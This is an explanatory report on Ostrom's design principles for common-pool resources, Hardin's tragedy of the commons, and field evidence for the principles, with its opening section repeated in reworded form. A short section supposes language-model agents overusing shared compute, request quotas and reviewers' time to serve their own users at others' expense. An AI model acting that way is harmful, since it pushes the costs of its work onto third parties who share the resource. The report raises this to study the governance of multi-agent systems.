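# Ostrom's Design Principles for Self-Governed Commons and Their Transfer to AI Agents

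## Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom's design principles are eight features that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) found in communities that had kept a shared resource productive for generations. Her cases included villages in Switzerland and Japan that shared mountain meadows and forests, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines who ran their own irrigation canals. She published the list in *Governing the Commons* in 1990 and received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009. The list was a response to the view, made famous by the biologist Garrett Hardin in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), that people who share a resource will ruin it unless somebody turns it into private property or a government restrains them.

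Researchers have recently begun to ask whether the same features would help with a new kind of user, the language-model agent. This is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, often with tools, memory and messages to other agents. Many agents can use the same computers, code and databases at once, and they can interfere with each other much as herders do on a crowded pasture. Whether arrangements like those of Ostrom's farmers could govern these agents depends first on what problem her principles solve.

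### Common-pool resources

A common-pool resource is one where excluding users is difficult and what one user takes is no longer available to others. Economists call the second property subtractability, or rivalry. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) give examples of both properties in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a review of the evidence twenty-two years after Hardin's essay. Fish, game and groundwater move around, so people can't be fenced out. When total use of an aquifer is close to its refill rate, one farmer's extra pumping raises the cost of pumping for all the others.

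In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson sorted goods into two types, private and public. Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent, also a political scientist, later treated exclusion and subtractability as matters of degree that vary separately, which gives four types.

| | What one user takes is gone for others | One user's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping users out is costly | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater, irrigation systems | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts, knowledge |
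| Keeping users out is cheap | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

A fishery can be used up like a private good, but it is as hard to keep people out of as a public good. Food, a private good, also runs out, but its owner decides who eats it. A weather forecast is a public good, and reading it doesn't use it up. Public goods have a different problem, which is that too few people pay to produce them.

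Many common-pool resources also renew themselves, within limits. The sustainable yield is the most that users together can take in one period without shrinking the stock in the next. It does not by itself determine how much each user may take.

### Hardin's argument

Hardin asked his readers to picture a pasture open to all. In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from the same essay, he credits the example to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Hardin's real subject was the growth of the human population, but people remember the pasture. In his argument, each herder considers whether to add one more animal. He would receive all the proceeds from it, a gain that Hardin put at nearly +1, but all the herders share the harm from the extra overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and every other herder reasons the same way. They keep adding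 animals until the pasture is ruined.

Hardin did not specify what fraction of the damage each herder bears. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but does 1.5 of damage, spread evenly over all ten. The owner bears 0.15 of the damage and nets 0.85. The other nine lose 0.15 each, or 1.35 in total, so the group is 0.5 worse off. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 but loses 1.5 (ten shares of 0.15), which leaves him 0.5 worse off than if nobody had added any.

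A herder who holds back while the other nine each add an animal still bears nine shares of damage and gains no extra animal, which leaves him at −1.35 instead of −0.5. Holding back leaves him 0.85 worse off whatever the others do, so in game theory terms, adding the animal is his dominant strategy. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) describes the same problem, in which the resource collapses anyway and the user who held back has also lost the short-term benefit.

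On a half-empty pasture, an extra animal worth 1 might do only 0.2 of damage, and the group would gain from it. If an animal is worth *v* and does total damage *d*, shared equally among *n* herders, its owner wants to add it whenever *v* is greater than *d*/*n*, while the group loses whenever *v* is less than *d*. The tragedy occurs when both are true, *d*/*n* < *v* < *d*, and this range widens as more herders join. With damage of 1.5 and a worth of 1, two herders are enough. Holding *d* fixed is a simplification, since on a real pasture each further animal tends to do more harm than the last.

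Hardin thought private property would prevent the tragedy where people can divide the resource. In the example, a sole owner of the pasture would bear the whole loss of 1.5 for a gain of 1, and so would not add the animal. He recommended coercive laws or taxes for the air and the sea, which nobody can fence. A charge of 1.35 on each extra animal, equal to the harm it does to the other nine herders, would turn the owner's 0.85 into −0.5, the same as the group's result. Hardin considered selling off crowded national parks, or keeping them public and rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He found all of these options objectionable but still thought them better than losing the parks.

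Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience. *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) recounts that he expected such appeals to weed out conscience in the long run. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected. His examples are taxes, parking meters and the law against bank robbery, all of which governments enforce, though taken literally the phrase would also cover a village that votes to fine its own overgrazers, which is close to what Ostrom later found.

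The conclusion also rests on assumptions about the herders' situation. Anyone may bring animals, so the grass that one herder spares feeds a newcomer's cattle. The herders also do not communicate or cooperate, which Frischmann and colleagues point out Hardin assumed without argument. Nor can they change the grazing rules. Ostrom liked to compare the herders with the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of failed cooperation. Investigators deliberately keep those suspects apart, but nobody separates the users of a pasture.

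Economists who modelled fisheries in the 1950s had made similar assumptions and a few more. Ostrom lists them in *Reformulating the Commons*: users are all alike, they maximise short-term profit with complete information, and they own only what they have already harvested. The last assumption is important because it means a user who leaves a fish in the water has no claim to it, and someone else can catch it.

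### Open access and common property

Ostrom (2008), in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources*, agreed with Hardin that users will overharvest a valuable resource under open access, where anyone may take from it and no rule limits how much. But she objected that he had confused open access with the joint property of a community, which made his conclusion "too sweeping".

Feeny and colleagues describe three alternatives to open access for common-pool resources: private property, state property, and communal property, where an identifiable group keeps outsiders out and regulates what its own members take. A resource may pass from one of these forms of governance to another. Hardin obscured this by using "a commons" to mean both the pasture and the terms on which people share it.

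Hardin's prediction fits open access well, and the depletion of whales in the open ocean is a classic case. But he did not mention that in many places, according to Feeny and colleagues, the ruin came only after someone, often a colonial government, destroyed an older communal system and so created open access. Nepal's own government did much the same. Alarmed by deforestation, it nationalised the forests in 1957, including many that villages had managed. Villagers lost control of the forests, but in practice the state did not keep anyone out, so people took what they could and deforestation sped up. From 1976 the government experimented with giving communal rights back.

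The Nepalese case shows why Ostrom defines an institution by practice. An institution is the set of rules people actually use, together with the arrangements for making, monitoring and enforcing them. If nobody enforces a forest law, the institution in that forest is what people do and expect of each other, rather than the written law.

Private property can fail in a similar way. In 1889 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled that oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Landowners above a single pool then had reason to pump as fast as they could, because each held valid title to his own land but the oil beneath it was still undivided.

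The same review by Feeny and colleagues also describes communal systems that broke down when powerful outsiders seized the resource, when land reform disrupted them, or when population growth and new markets raised the pressure. They argue that private, state and communal property can all work and that all three sometimes fail. This doesn't mean that communities usually manage well, but it is enough to refute a prediction of inevitable ruin.

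In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) eventually conceded that, judging from his critics, his biggest mistake had been to leave out the adjective "unmanaged". He wrote that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails. But he still described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, which leaves no obvious place for a village that manages its own meadow.

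### How Ostrom arrived at the principles

By the 1980s anthropologists, historians and engineers had described hundreds of fisheries, forests and canals, but they used different vocabularies and recorded few of the same details, which made it hard to find out why some communities succeeded. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University spent more than two years on a common coding manual, a fixed set of questions about who the users were, what they did, which rules they followed and what condition the resource was in. They screened over 500 case studies, but only a small number were complete enough to code. These covered 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organisation.

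Ostrom at first hoped to identify the specific rules associated with success, but she could not. The team had counted 27 kinds of rule on who may use a resource and 112 on how users may harvest it, and what worked in one place was absent or harmful in another. In 1988 she gave up that search and looked instead for broader regularities that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from her research centre, gives two tests for a successful institution: whether it makes the resource more likely to last, and whether it persists across generations because users comply with its rules.

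The name "design principles" has misled people. Ostrom did not mean that the farmers and fishers had the principles in mind when they set up their systems, and she later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better term. In the form given by *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table based on her 1990 book, they come to this:

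1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows where the resource begins and ends, and which people or households have the right to take from it.
2. Benefits in proportion to costs. The amount a user may take suits local conditions, and it bears some relation to the labour, materials or money that the user has to put in.
3. Collective choice. Most of the people whom the rules affect belong to the group that can change them.
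4. Monitoring. Those who check the state of the resource and the behaviour of its users are users themselves, or answer to the users at least in part.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence, and they come from other users or from officials who answer to them.
6. Conflict resolution. Users and officials can quickly reach a cheap, local place to settle their disputes.
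7. Recognition of the right to organise. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions, and the users can count on keeping their rights to the resource for a long time.
8. Nested enterprises. Where the resource is part of a larger system, people organise its use, upkeep, monitoring and enforcement in several layers, with small units inside larger ones.

Ostrom's principles specify which questions a community should settle but leave the answers open. Clear boundaries, for example, might be set by a village register in one valley and by ownership of irrigated land in the next. Ostrom drew the principles from cases she had already seen, so their agreement with those cases is weak evidence that they cause success. Later reviews have tested the principles on other field studies and refined the wording of three.

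Several principles correspond directly to Hardin's assumptions. Clear boundaries end open access. Collective choice gives the herders the power to change their rules, and government recognition protects that power from outside interference. An agreement alone would not be enough. If the ten herders promise one another to add no animals, any one of them still gains 0.85 by breaking the promise. Suppose the others notice a breach with probability *p* and impose a fine *F*. A herder who cares only about his own return will still gain by cheating if *p* × *F* is less than 0.85. A fine of 2 imposed on half of all cheats averages 1 per cheat, which is enough to deter him, but the same fine has no effect if nobody collects it. Monitoring and sanctions therefore have to come together.

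Seen this way, graduated sanctions are rather puzzling, because the first penalty is small by design. A fine of 0.1 would not deter anyone who reasons like Hardin's herder about a single season. A herder who will be there next year must also consider the larger penalties for repeat offences, which partly resolves the puzzle. I think the rest of the explanation, on Ostrom's account, lies in who the users are.

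## Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom's design principles are eight features that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) found in communities that had kept a shared resource productive for generations. These communities included villages in Switzerland and Japan that shared mountain meadows and forests, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines who ran their own irrigation canals. She published the list in *Governing the Commons* in 1990 and received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009. Ostrom was responding to the view, which the biologist Garrett Hardin made famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), that people who share a resource will ruin it unless somebody turns it into private property or a government restrains them.

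Researchers have recently begun to ask whether the same features would help govern language-model agents. These are programs in which a large language model chooses actions, often with tools, memory and messages to other agents. Many agents can use the same computers, code and databases at once, and they can interfere with each other much as herders do on a crowded pasture. Whether arrangements like those of Ostrom's farmers could govern them depends first on what problem her principles solve.

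### Common-pool resources

A common-pool resource is one where it is hard to exclude users and where what one user takes is no longer available to others. Economists call the second property subtractability, or rivalry. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) give examples of both properties in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a review of the evidence twenty-two years after Hardin's essay. Fish, game and groundwater move, so it is hard to control who has access to them. When total use of an aquifer is close to the rate at which it refills, one farmer's extra pumping makes pumping more expensive for all the others.

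In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson sorted goods into two types, private and public. The political scientists Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent later treated exclusion and subtractability as matters of degree that vary separately, which gives four types.

| | What one user takes is gone for others | One user's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping users out is costly | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater, irrigation systems | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts, knowledge |
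| Keeping users out is cheap | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

Public goods, such as weather forecasts, aren't used up when people use them, but too few people pay to produce them. Private goods, such as food, do run out, but their owners decide who gets to use them. A fishery can be exhausted as easily as a private good, and it is hard to keep people out of it, as with a public good.

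Many common-pool resources also renew themselves, within limits. The sustainable yield is the most that all users together can take in one period without shrinking the stock in the next. It doesn't determine how much each user may take.

### Hardin's argument

Hardin asked his readers to picture a pasture open to all. In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from the same essay, he credits the image to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. His real subject was the growth of the human population, but people remember the pasture. Each herder considers whether to add one more animal. He would receive all the proceeds from it, a gain that Hardin put at nearly +1, but he would bear only a fraction of the −1 in harm from overgrazing, because all the herders share it. So he adds the animal. The other herders reason the same way, and they all keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture.

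Hardin did not specify what fraction of the damage each herder bears. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but does 1.5 of damage, spread evenly over all ten. The owner bears 0.15 of the damage and nets 0.85. The other nine lose 0.15 each, or 1.35 in total, so the group is 0.5 worse off. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 but loses 0.15 for each of the ten animals, leaving him 0.5 worse off than if nobody had added any.

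One herder's good intentions do not help much. If he holds back while the other nine go ahead, he still bears nine shares of damage but gains no extra animal, which leaves him at −1.35 instead of the −0.5 he would get by joining them. Restraint leaves him 0.85 worse off whatever the others do, so adding the animal is what game theorists call his dominant strategy. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) describes the same problem, in which the resource collapses anyway and the user who held back has also lost the short-term benefit.

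The group gains from an extra animal if the damage is small enough, as on a half-empty pasture, where it might be only 0.2. If the animal is worth *v* and does total damage *d*, shared among *n* herders, its owner wants to add it whenever *v* is greater than *d*/*n*, but the group loses whenever *v* is less than *d*. The tragedy occurs when *d*/*n* < *v* < *d*, a range that widens as more herders join. With damage of 1.5 and a worth of 1, two herders are enough. Holding *d* fixed is a simplification, since on a real pasture each further animal tends to do more harm than the last.

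Hardin saw two ways to avoid the tragedy. Where people can divide the resource, private property works. In the example, a sole owner of the pasture would bear the whole loss of 1.5 for a gain of 1, and so would not add the animal. Air and water are hard to fence, so he recommended coercive laws or taxes to protect them from pollution. A tax would also work on the pasture. If each extra animal were taxed at 1.35, the harm it does to the other nine herders, its owner's gain of 0.85 would become a loss of 0.5, the same as the group's. For crowded national parks, Hardin considered selling them, or keeping them public and rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He found all of these options objectionable but better than losing the parks.

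Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) recount in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* that he expected such appeals to eliminate conscience in the long run. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected. Taken literally, the phrase would cover a village that votes to fine its own overgrazers, which is close to what Ostrom later found. But Hardin's examples are taxes, parking meters and the law against bank robbery, all of which are enforced by a government.

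The conclusion also rests on three assumptions about the herders' situation. Anyone may bring animals, so the grass that one herder spares feeds a newcomer's cattle. The herders do not talk to each other; Frischmann and colleagues point out that Hardin excluded communication and cooperation by assumption. And the herders cannot change the grazing rules. Ostrom contrasted real users with the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of failed cooperation, because investigators deliberately keep the suspects apart, while nobody does this to the users of a pasture.

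Economists who modelled such resources from the 1950s onward made similar assumptions and added a few more. Ostrom lists them in *Reformulating the Commons*: users are all alike, they maximise short-term profit with complete information, and they own only what they have already harvested. The last assumption gives users little reason to leave a fish in the water, because someone else can land it and own it.

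### Open access and common property

Ostrom (2008), in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources*, agreed with Hardin that users will overharvest a valuable resource under open access, where anyone may take from it and no rule limits how much. But she objected that Hardin had confused open access with the joint property of a community, which made his conclusion "too sweeping".

Feeny and colleagues describe three alternatives to open access for governing a common-pool resource: private property, state property, and communal property, in which an identifiable group excludes outsiders and regulates what its members take. These arrangements are distinct from the resource itself, which may pass from one to another. Hardin obscured this distinction by using "commons" for both the pasture and the terms on which people share it.

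Hardin's prediction fits open access well, and the depletion of whales in the open ocean is a classic case. But Feeny and colleagues add, as Hardin had not, that in many places the ruin came only after someone, often a colonial government, destroyed an older communal system and so created open access. Nepal's own government did much the same in 1957 when, alarmed by deforestation, it nationalised the forests, including many that villages had held in common. Because villagers had lost control of the forests and the state did not keep people out, many took what they could, and deforestation sped up. In 1976 the government began to experiment with giving communal rights back.

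The Nepalese case shows why a useful definition of an institution has to refer to practice. An institution is a set of rules actually in use, together with the arrangements for making, monitoring and enforcing them, so a forest law that nobody enforces is not an institution.

Private property can fail in a similar way. In 1889 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied the doctrine that oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Each landowner above a shared pool held good title to his own land, but his neighbors could drain the oil beneath it, so they all had reason to pump as fast as they could.

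Feeny and colleagues also describe communal systems that broke down when powerful groups seized the resource, when land reform disrupted them, or when population growth and new markets raised the pressure. They claim that private, state and communal property can all work and that all three sometimes fail. This is a weaker claim than that communities usually manage resources well, but it is enough to refute a prediction of inevitable ruin.

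Hardin (1998) later conceded in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that, judging from his critics, his biggest mistake had been leaving out the adjective "unmanaged". He wrote that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails. But he still described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, which leaves no obvious place for a village that manages its own meadow.

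### How Ostrom arrived at the principles

By the 1980s anthropologists, historians and engineers had described hundreds of fisheries, forests and canals, but they used different vocabularies and recorded few of the same things, which made it hard to find out why some communities succeeded. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University spent more than two years on a common coding manual, a fixed set of questions for every case: who the users were, what they did, what condition the resource was in, and which rules they followed. They screened over 500 case studies, and the small number complete enough to code covered 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organisation.

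Ostrom at first hoped to identify the specific rules associated with success, but she could not. The team had counted 27 different rules on who may use a resource and 112 on how users may harvest it, and the rules associated with success in one place were not reliably associated with it in the next. She then looked for broader regularities that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from her research centre, the Ostrom Workshop, gives two tests for a successful institution: whether it makes the resource more likely to last, and whether it persists across generations because users comply with its rules.

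The name "design principles" has misled people. Ostrom did not mean that the farmers and fishers had the principles in mind when they set up their systems, and she later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better term. A table based on her 1990 book, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, lists all eight. In plain words they are:

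1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows where the resource begins and ends, and which people or households have the right to take from it.
2. Benefits in proportion to costs. The amount a user may take suits local conditions, and it bears some relation to the labour, materials or money that the user has to put in.
3. Collective choice. Most of the people whom the rules affect belong to the group that can change them.
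4. Monitoring. Those who check the state of the resource and the behaviour of its users are users themselves, or answer to the users at least in part.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence, and they come from other users or from officials who answer to them.
6. Conflict resolution. Users and officials can quickly reach a cheap, local place to settle their disputes.
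7. Recognition of the right to organise. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions, and the users can count on keeping their rights to the resource for a long time.
8. Nested enterprises. Where the resource is part of a larger system, people organise its use, upkeep, monitoring and enforcement in several layers, with small units inside larger ones.

Ostrom's principles identify the questions a community has to settle, but each community must still find its own answers. For example, one community might set clear boundaries by residence, and another by membership in an association. Ostrom derived the principles from cases she had already studied, so their fit with those cases is weak evidence that they cause success. Later reviews have tested them against other field studies.

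Several principles correspond directly to Hardin's assumptions. Clear boundaries end open access. Collective choice gives the herders the power to change their rules, and government recognition protects that power from outside interference. But an agreement alone would not be enough. If the ten herders promise to add no animals, each can still gain 0.85 by breaking the promise. Suppose the others notice a breach with probability *p* and impose a fine *F*. A herder who cares only about his own return will cheat as long as *p* × *F* is less than 0.85. With an even chance of detection, a fine of 2 averages 1, which is enough to deter him. The fine has no effect if nobody collects it, so monitoring and sanctions have to come together.

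Graduated sanctions are puzzling from this perspective, because the first penalty is small by design and a fine of 0.1 would not deter anyone who reasons like Hardin's herder about a single season. One reason they work may be that a herder who will be there next year must also consider the larger penalties for repeat offences. The other is probably that real users differ from Hardin's herder. Frischmann and colleagues explain that Ostrom replaced the perfect calculator of the older theory with fallible people who learn norms from one another and care about trust and reputation. A small fine may be enough to remind such people of the norm.

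### What AI agents share

AI agents can also overuse shared resources. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, call open-source codebases, public databases and computing capacity "artificial commons". Computing capacity is the simplest case, since a processor that is busy with one agent's job is not free for another's. Request quotas work in much the same way, because an online service typically limits how many requests it accepts a minute from one account. If ten agents share an account limited to 1,000 requests a minute, an agent that sends each failed request five times over may finish its own job sooner while the other nine wait.

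Code and data need more care, because copying a file takes nothing away from anyone. The scarce resource is the work of maintaining and reviewing them. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point about datasets, which somebody has to host, document and curate. Reviewers' time is similarly limited for shared code. An agent can write a proposed change in minutes, but a person may need an hour to check it and can't spend that hour on other proposals. Hardin noted that a commons can also suffer from what people put into it, such as sewage. Agents that fill a public database with careless entries do this kind of harm.

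The fit with Ostrom's category is imperfect, however. Keeping boats off an ocean is expensive, but the operator of a computing cluster can cancel an agent's access key in seconds. Where one operator controls the whole resource, it can assign each agent a share, and this version of Hardin's private-property remedy may be enough. Self-governing institutions look more useful where no single operator controls all the agents, as with public code repositories and the volunteers who maintain them.

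The usual alternative to an institution is a per-act rule, which applies to each agent's actions one at a time. "Never delete a file that you did not create" is a sensible per-act rule. But such rules are poorly suited to preventing damage that appears only when many actions add up, because one more cow on the pasture or one more request to a busy server does no noticeable harm. Even a fixed limit for each agent can fail, for instance when the number of agents grows.

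Several recent works use this to make a wider argument about alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act as people intend. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that individually aligned agents can still produce unsafe outcomes together when they share finite resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that training each model may not be enough, and proposes aligning whole systems of agents through their roles, incentives, observability and accountability. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) offers seven principles for such institutions and calls for experiments that compare different arrangements.

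An agent that faithfully serves its own user is in the herder's position and could cause the same failure, because its user gets the whole benefit of an extra request while strangers bear most of the harm. A better-trained agent might count everyone's losses, see the −0.5, and stop, if it knew how much damage all the requests did together. But its user would then forgo 0.85 each time and might switch to a less scrupulous agent, which is roughly what Hardin feared about conscience. Experiments are needed to find out how often real agents behave this way.

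A separate literature covers who should own AI itself. Garrido-Merchán surveys data cooperatives, public computing programmes and groups that release models openly, and classifies them by the eight principles. In those arrangements people are the users and AI is the shared resource, whereas in this report the agents are the users. Both issues can arise with the same machines. Universities that buy a cluster together have to agree on who pays for it and who belongs to the group, and once it is running their agents will compete for time on it.

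## How well field studies support the principles

Ostrom drew her principles partly from Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its farmers own their hay meadows, grain fields and houses privately but share the forests and the alp, a summer pasture above 2,000 metres.

### A pasture that lasted

Robert Netting (1976), in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common*, traces this mixture of ownership to the land. Grass on the alp is too thin to cut for hay, and the best grazing shifts during the summer, so private plots would need a lot of fencing for little return. On a shared pasture, a few men can herd and milk the whole village's cows while everyone else makes hay.

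Twenty-two residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate the alp, the forests and the waste land. Outsiders, even those who bought land in the village, could use these commons only if the existing members admitted them. A 1517 rule imposed a heavy fine on any citizen who sent more cows to the alp than he could feed over the winter. The village still enforced this rule when Netting wrote.

The winter rule changes the calculation for Hardin's herder, because each extra cow needs hay from a private meadow and the valley has only so much meadow. But the rule limits cows by the supply of hay rather than the supply of grass on the alp. If better manuring doubled the hay crop, the rule would allow twice as many cows, whatever the state of the pasture. The owners were well placed to notice if the pasture declined, because they visited their cows on Sundays and worse grass soon meant less milk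 and cheese.

Most of the other principles are easy to find in Törbel too. The cattle owners gave a few days' work each year to repair corrals, clear paths and spread manure. A code of 1531 covered the settlement of disputes, and Netting found no sign that nobles or the church had contested the village's rights to the alp. Graduated sanctions are harder to find, since he describes the fines as severe.

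Not every Swiss village manages its commons as Törbel does. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) cites a review of Alpine pastures that found many legal forms and at least five ways of setting each farmer's share. The review found few reports of overuse. When overuse did occur, either the rules on entry and grazing were too weak, or several villages used the same alp with no rules above the village level. The second problem is a failure of nesting, the eighth principle.

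### A fishery that could not keep newcomers out

*Analyzing Institutional Failures and Fragilities* (Ostrom, 2015), a reissued chapter of the same book, describes fishers in Sri Lanka who had devised a system for taking turns at an inshore fishery, which spread the risk of bad days fairly among them. But they could not enforce a rule against new entrants, and their profits steadily fell as more people joined.

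A hypothetical example shows why a fair rotation was not enough. Suppose the fishery yields a catch worth 1,000 a year and each net costs 20 a year to run. With 20 nets taking equal turns, each brings in 50 and earns a profit of 30. That profit attracts newcomers. With 50 nets, each brings in only 20, which just covers its cost, so the fishery's entire profit has been spent on surplus nets. Economists call this rent dissipation. It can happen even if the fish survive and everyone keeps to the rota.

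Törbel's villagers had limited entry in 1483, before they adopted the winter rule. Turkish fisheries show a similar contrast. Fishers at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir never established effective rules, and both places were overcrowded. The SES Library, a collection of case studies, describes a Turkish lagoon where a cooperative had exclusive legal rights to the fish and patrolled the boundaries itself. Fishing there stayed within sustainable limits.

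### Support for each principle

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covered 91 studies that appeared after Ostrom's book and bore on the principles, whether or not they mentioned them. Two coders scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score counted if they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork. An earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), covered 112 studies and had a higher average, 4.01.

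The more informative part of the 2010 review covers 77 individual cases. For each case, the reviewers recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They left a blank where the original author gave too little information. They also split principles 1, 2 and 4 into two parts each, making eleven components. The table rearranges their counts to show how often communities succeeded with and without each component. A success with the component or a failure without it counts in favour of the theory, and the last column divides the number of cases in favour by the number against.

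| Component | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Cases for ÷ cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
| 2A. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
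| 4A. Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| 4B. Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

Every component has at least twice as many cases for it as against it. But the numbers of cases are small, especially for proportional benefits, where only 22 had the necessary information. Cox and colleagues also tested each component separately for significance, and all but nested layers passed at the usual 5% level. Running eleven tests raises the odds that at least one will pass by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by eleven, which gives about 0.45%. Only six components pass at that level: user boundaries, both halves of principle 2, collective choice, and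 both components of monitoring. The evidence for the other five, including graduated sanctions, is weaker than the review's summary suggests.

The reviewers split the three principles because each combined conditions that can occur separately. Villagers may know who belongs to their group but not where their forest ends. A rule may suit the local ecology but give most of the water to people who do none of the maintenance. For monitoring, it made a large difference whether guards answered to the users. Two Nepalese forests both had hired guards, but users paid and supervised the guards in the first, while local authorities paid them in the second. By the end of the study, overcutting was becoming a problem in the second forest.

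Their final list divides monitoring differently, into watching the users and watching the resource, with accountable monitors for both. A village can catch every rule-breaker and still ruin its forest if the rules allow too much cutting and nobody measures the trees.

### Combinations of principles

Row-by-row counts can mislead if the principles depend on one another. Suppose villages fall into four equally large groups: one with monitors and fines, one with only monitors, one with only fines, and one with neither. If only the first group succeeds, then half of the villages with monitors succeed and none of those without monitors do. Monitoring appears to work half the time, when in this example it always works with fines and never without them. The first section's arithmetic gives a reason to expect this pattern, since a fine deters nobody if the chance of detection is zero.

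Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, looked for such patterns in 69 of the earlier review's cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. They recoded the cases and used a stricter definition of success, requiring that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users were free of serious conflict and distrust. The 39 successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven components, compared with 4.3 for the failures. Among irrigation systems, 30% of those with fewer than six components succeeded, compared with 86% of those with more than nine. The success rates were 20% and 83% for forests, and 0% and 100% for fisheries.

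Their main method was qualitative comparative analysis, which records each case as an outcome and a list of conditions that are present or absent. A computer then removes conditions that make no difference. For example, if communities succeed with A, B and C, and also with A and B but without C, the analysis reduces both combinations to "A and B". A condition is necessary if every successful case has it, and a combination is sufficient if every case that has it succeeds. Several combinations can be sufficient for the same outcome.

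The method needs complete information, which only 27 of the 69 cases had. In these, Baggio and colleagues found four combinations that led to success, each with nine or ten of the eleven components. Most shared a core of clear resource boundaries, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and conflict resolution, and all four also included clear user boundaries. They differed in what they left out:

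- collective choice and the right to organise
- local fit and graduated sanctions
- the presence of active monitors, and nested layers
- local fit alone

Baggio and colleagues conclude that local fit and proportional benefits are essential to success for every type of resource. The case is good for proportional benefits but weaker for local fit. Two of the four combinations do not include local fit, although it was common among successes and rare among failures in the larger set of cases.

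The importance of each principle also seemed to depend on the type of resource. Clear user boundaries were especially important where the resource moves, as tuna do, and accountable monitors mattered more for forests and irrigation. A farmer at the end of a canal can look upstream to see who has taken the water, but nobody can watch a whole fishing ground. The fishery results are the least certain, since only seven of the 20 fisheries had any information on whether monitors were accountable. To test the effect of such gaps, the researchers reran the analysis with every component that lacked data marked absent, and again with every one marked present. The results made them wary of relying on any exact combination.

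More recent researchers have collected their own data. Vallury, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the institutional foundations of adaptive water governance in South India*, studied 50 irrigation villages through written records, interviews and group discussions. The 37 most successful villages had 7.9 components on average and the six least successful had 5.7. Villages with every component analysed tended to succeed whatever their size, while villages with fewer households could succeed without either graduated sanctions or official recognition of their right to organise.

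Accountable monitors were the best-supported component in the 2010 review, but only three of the 50 villages had them, so Vallury and colleagues dropped that component from the analysis. They suggest that the non-profit organisation that helped the villages write their rules may have acted as an outside supervisor. They call eight other components necessary for success because these were common to the combinations they found. But their best set of combinations accounted for only about 45% of the success in the sample, as the method measures it, so not every successful village necessarily had all eight.

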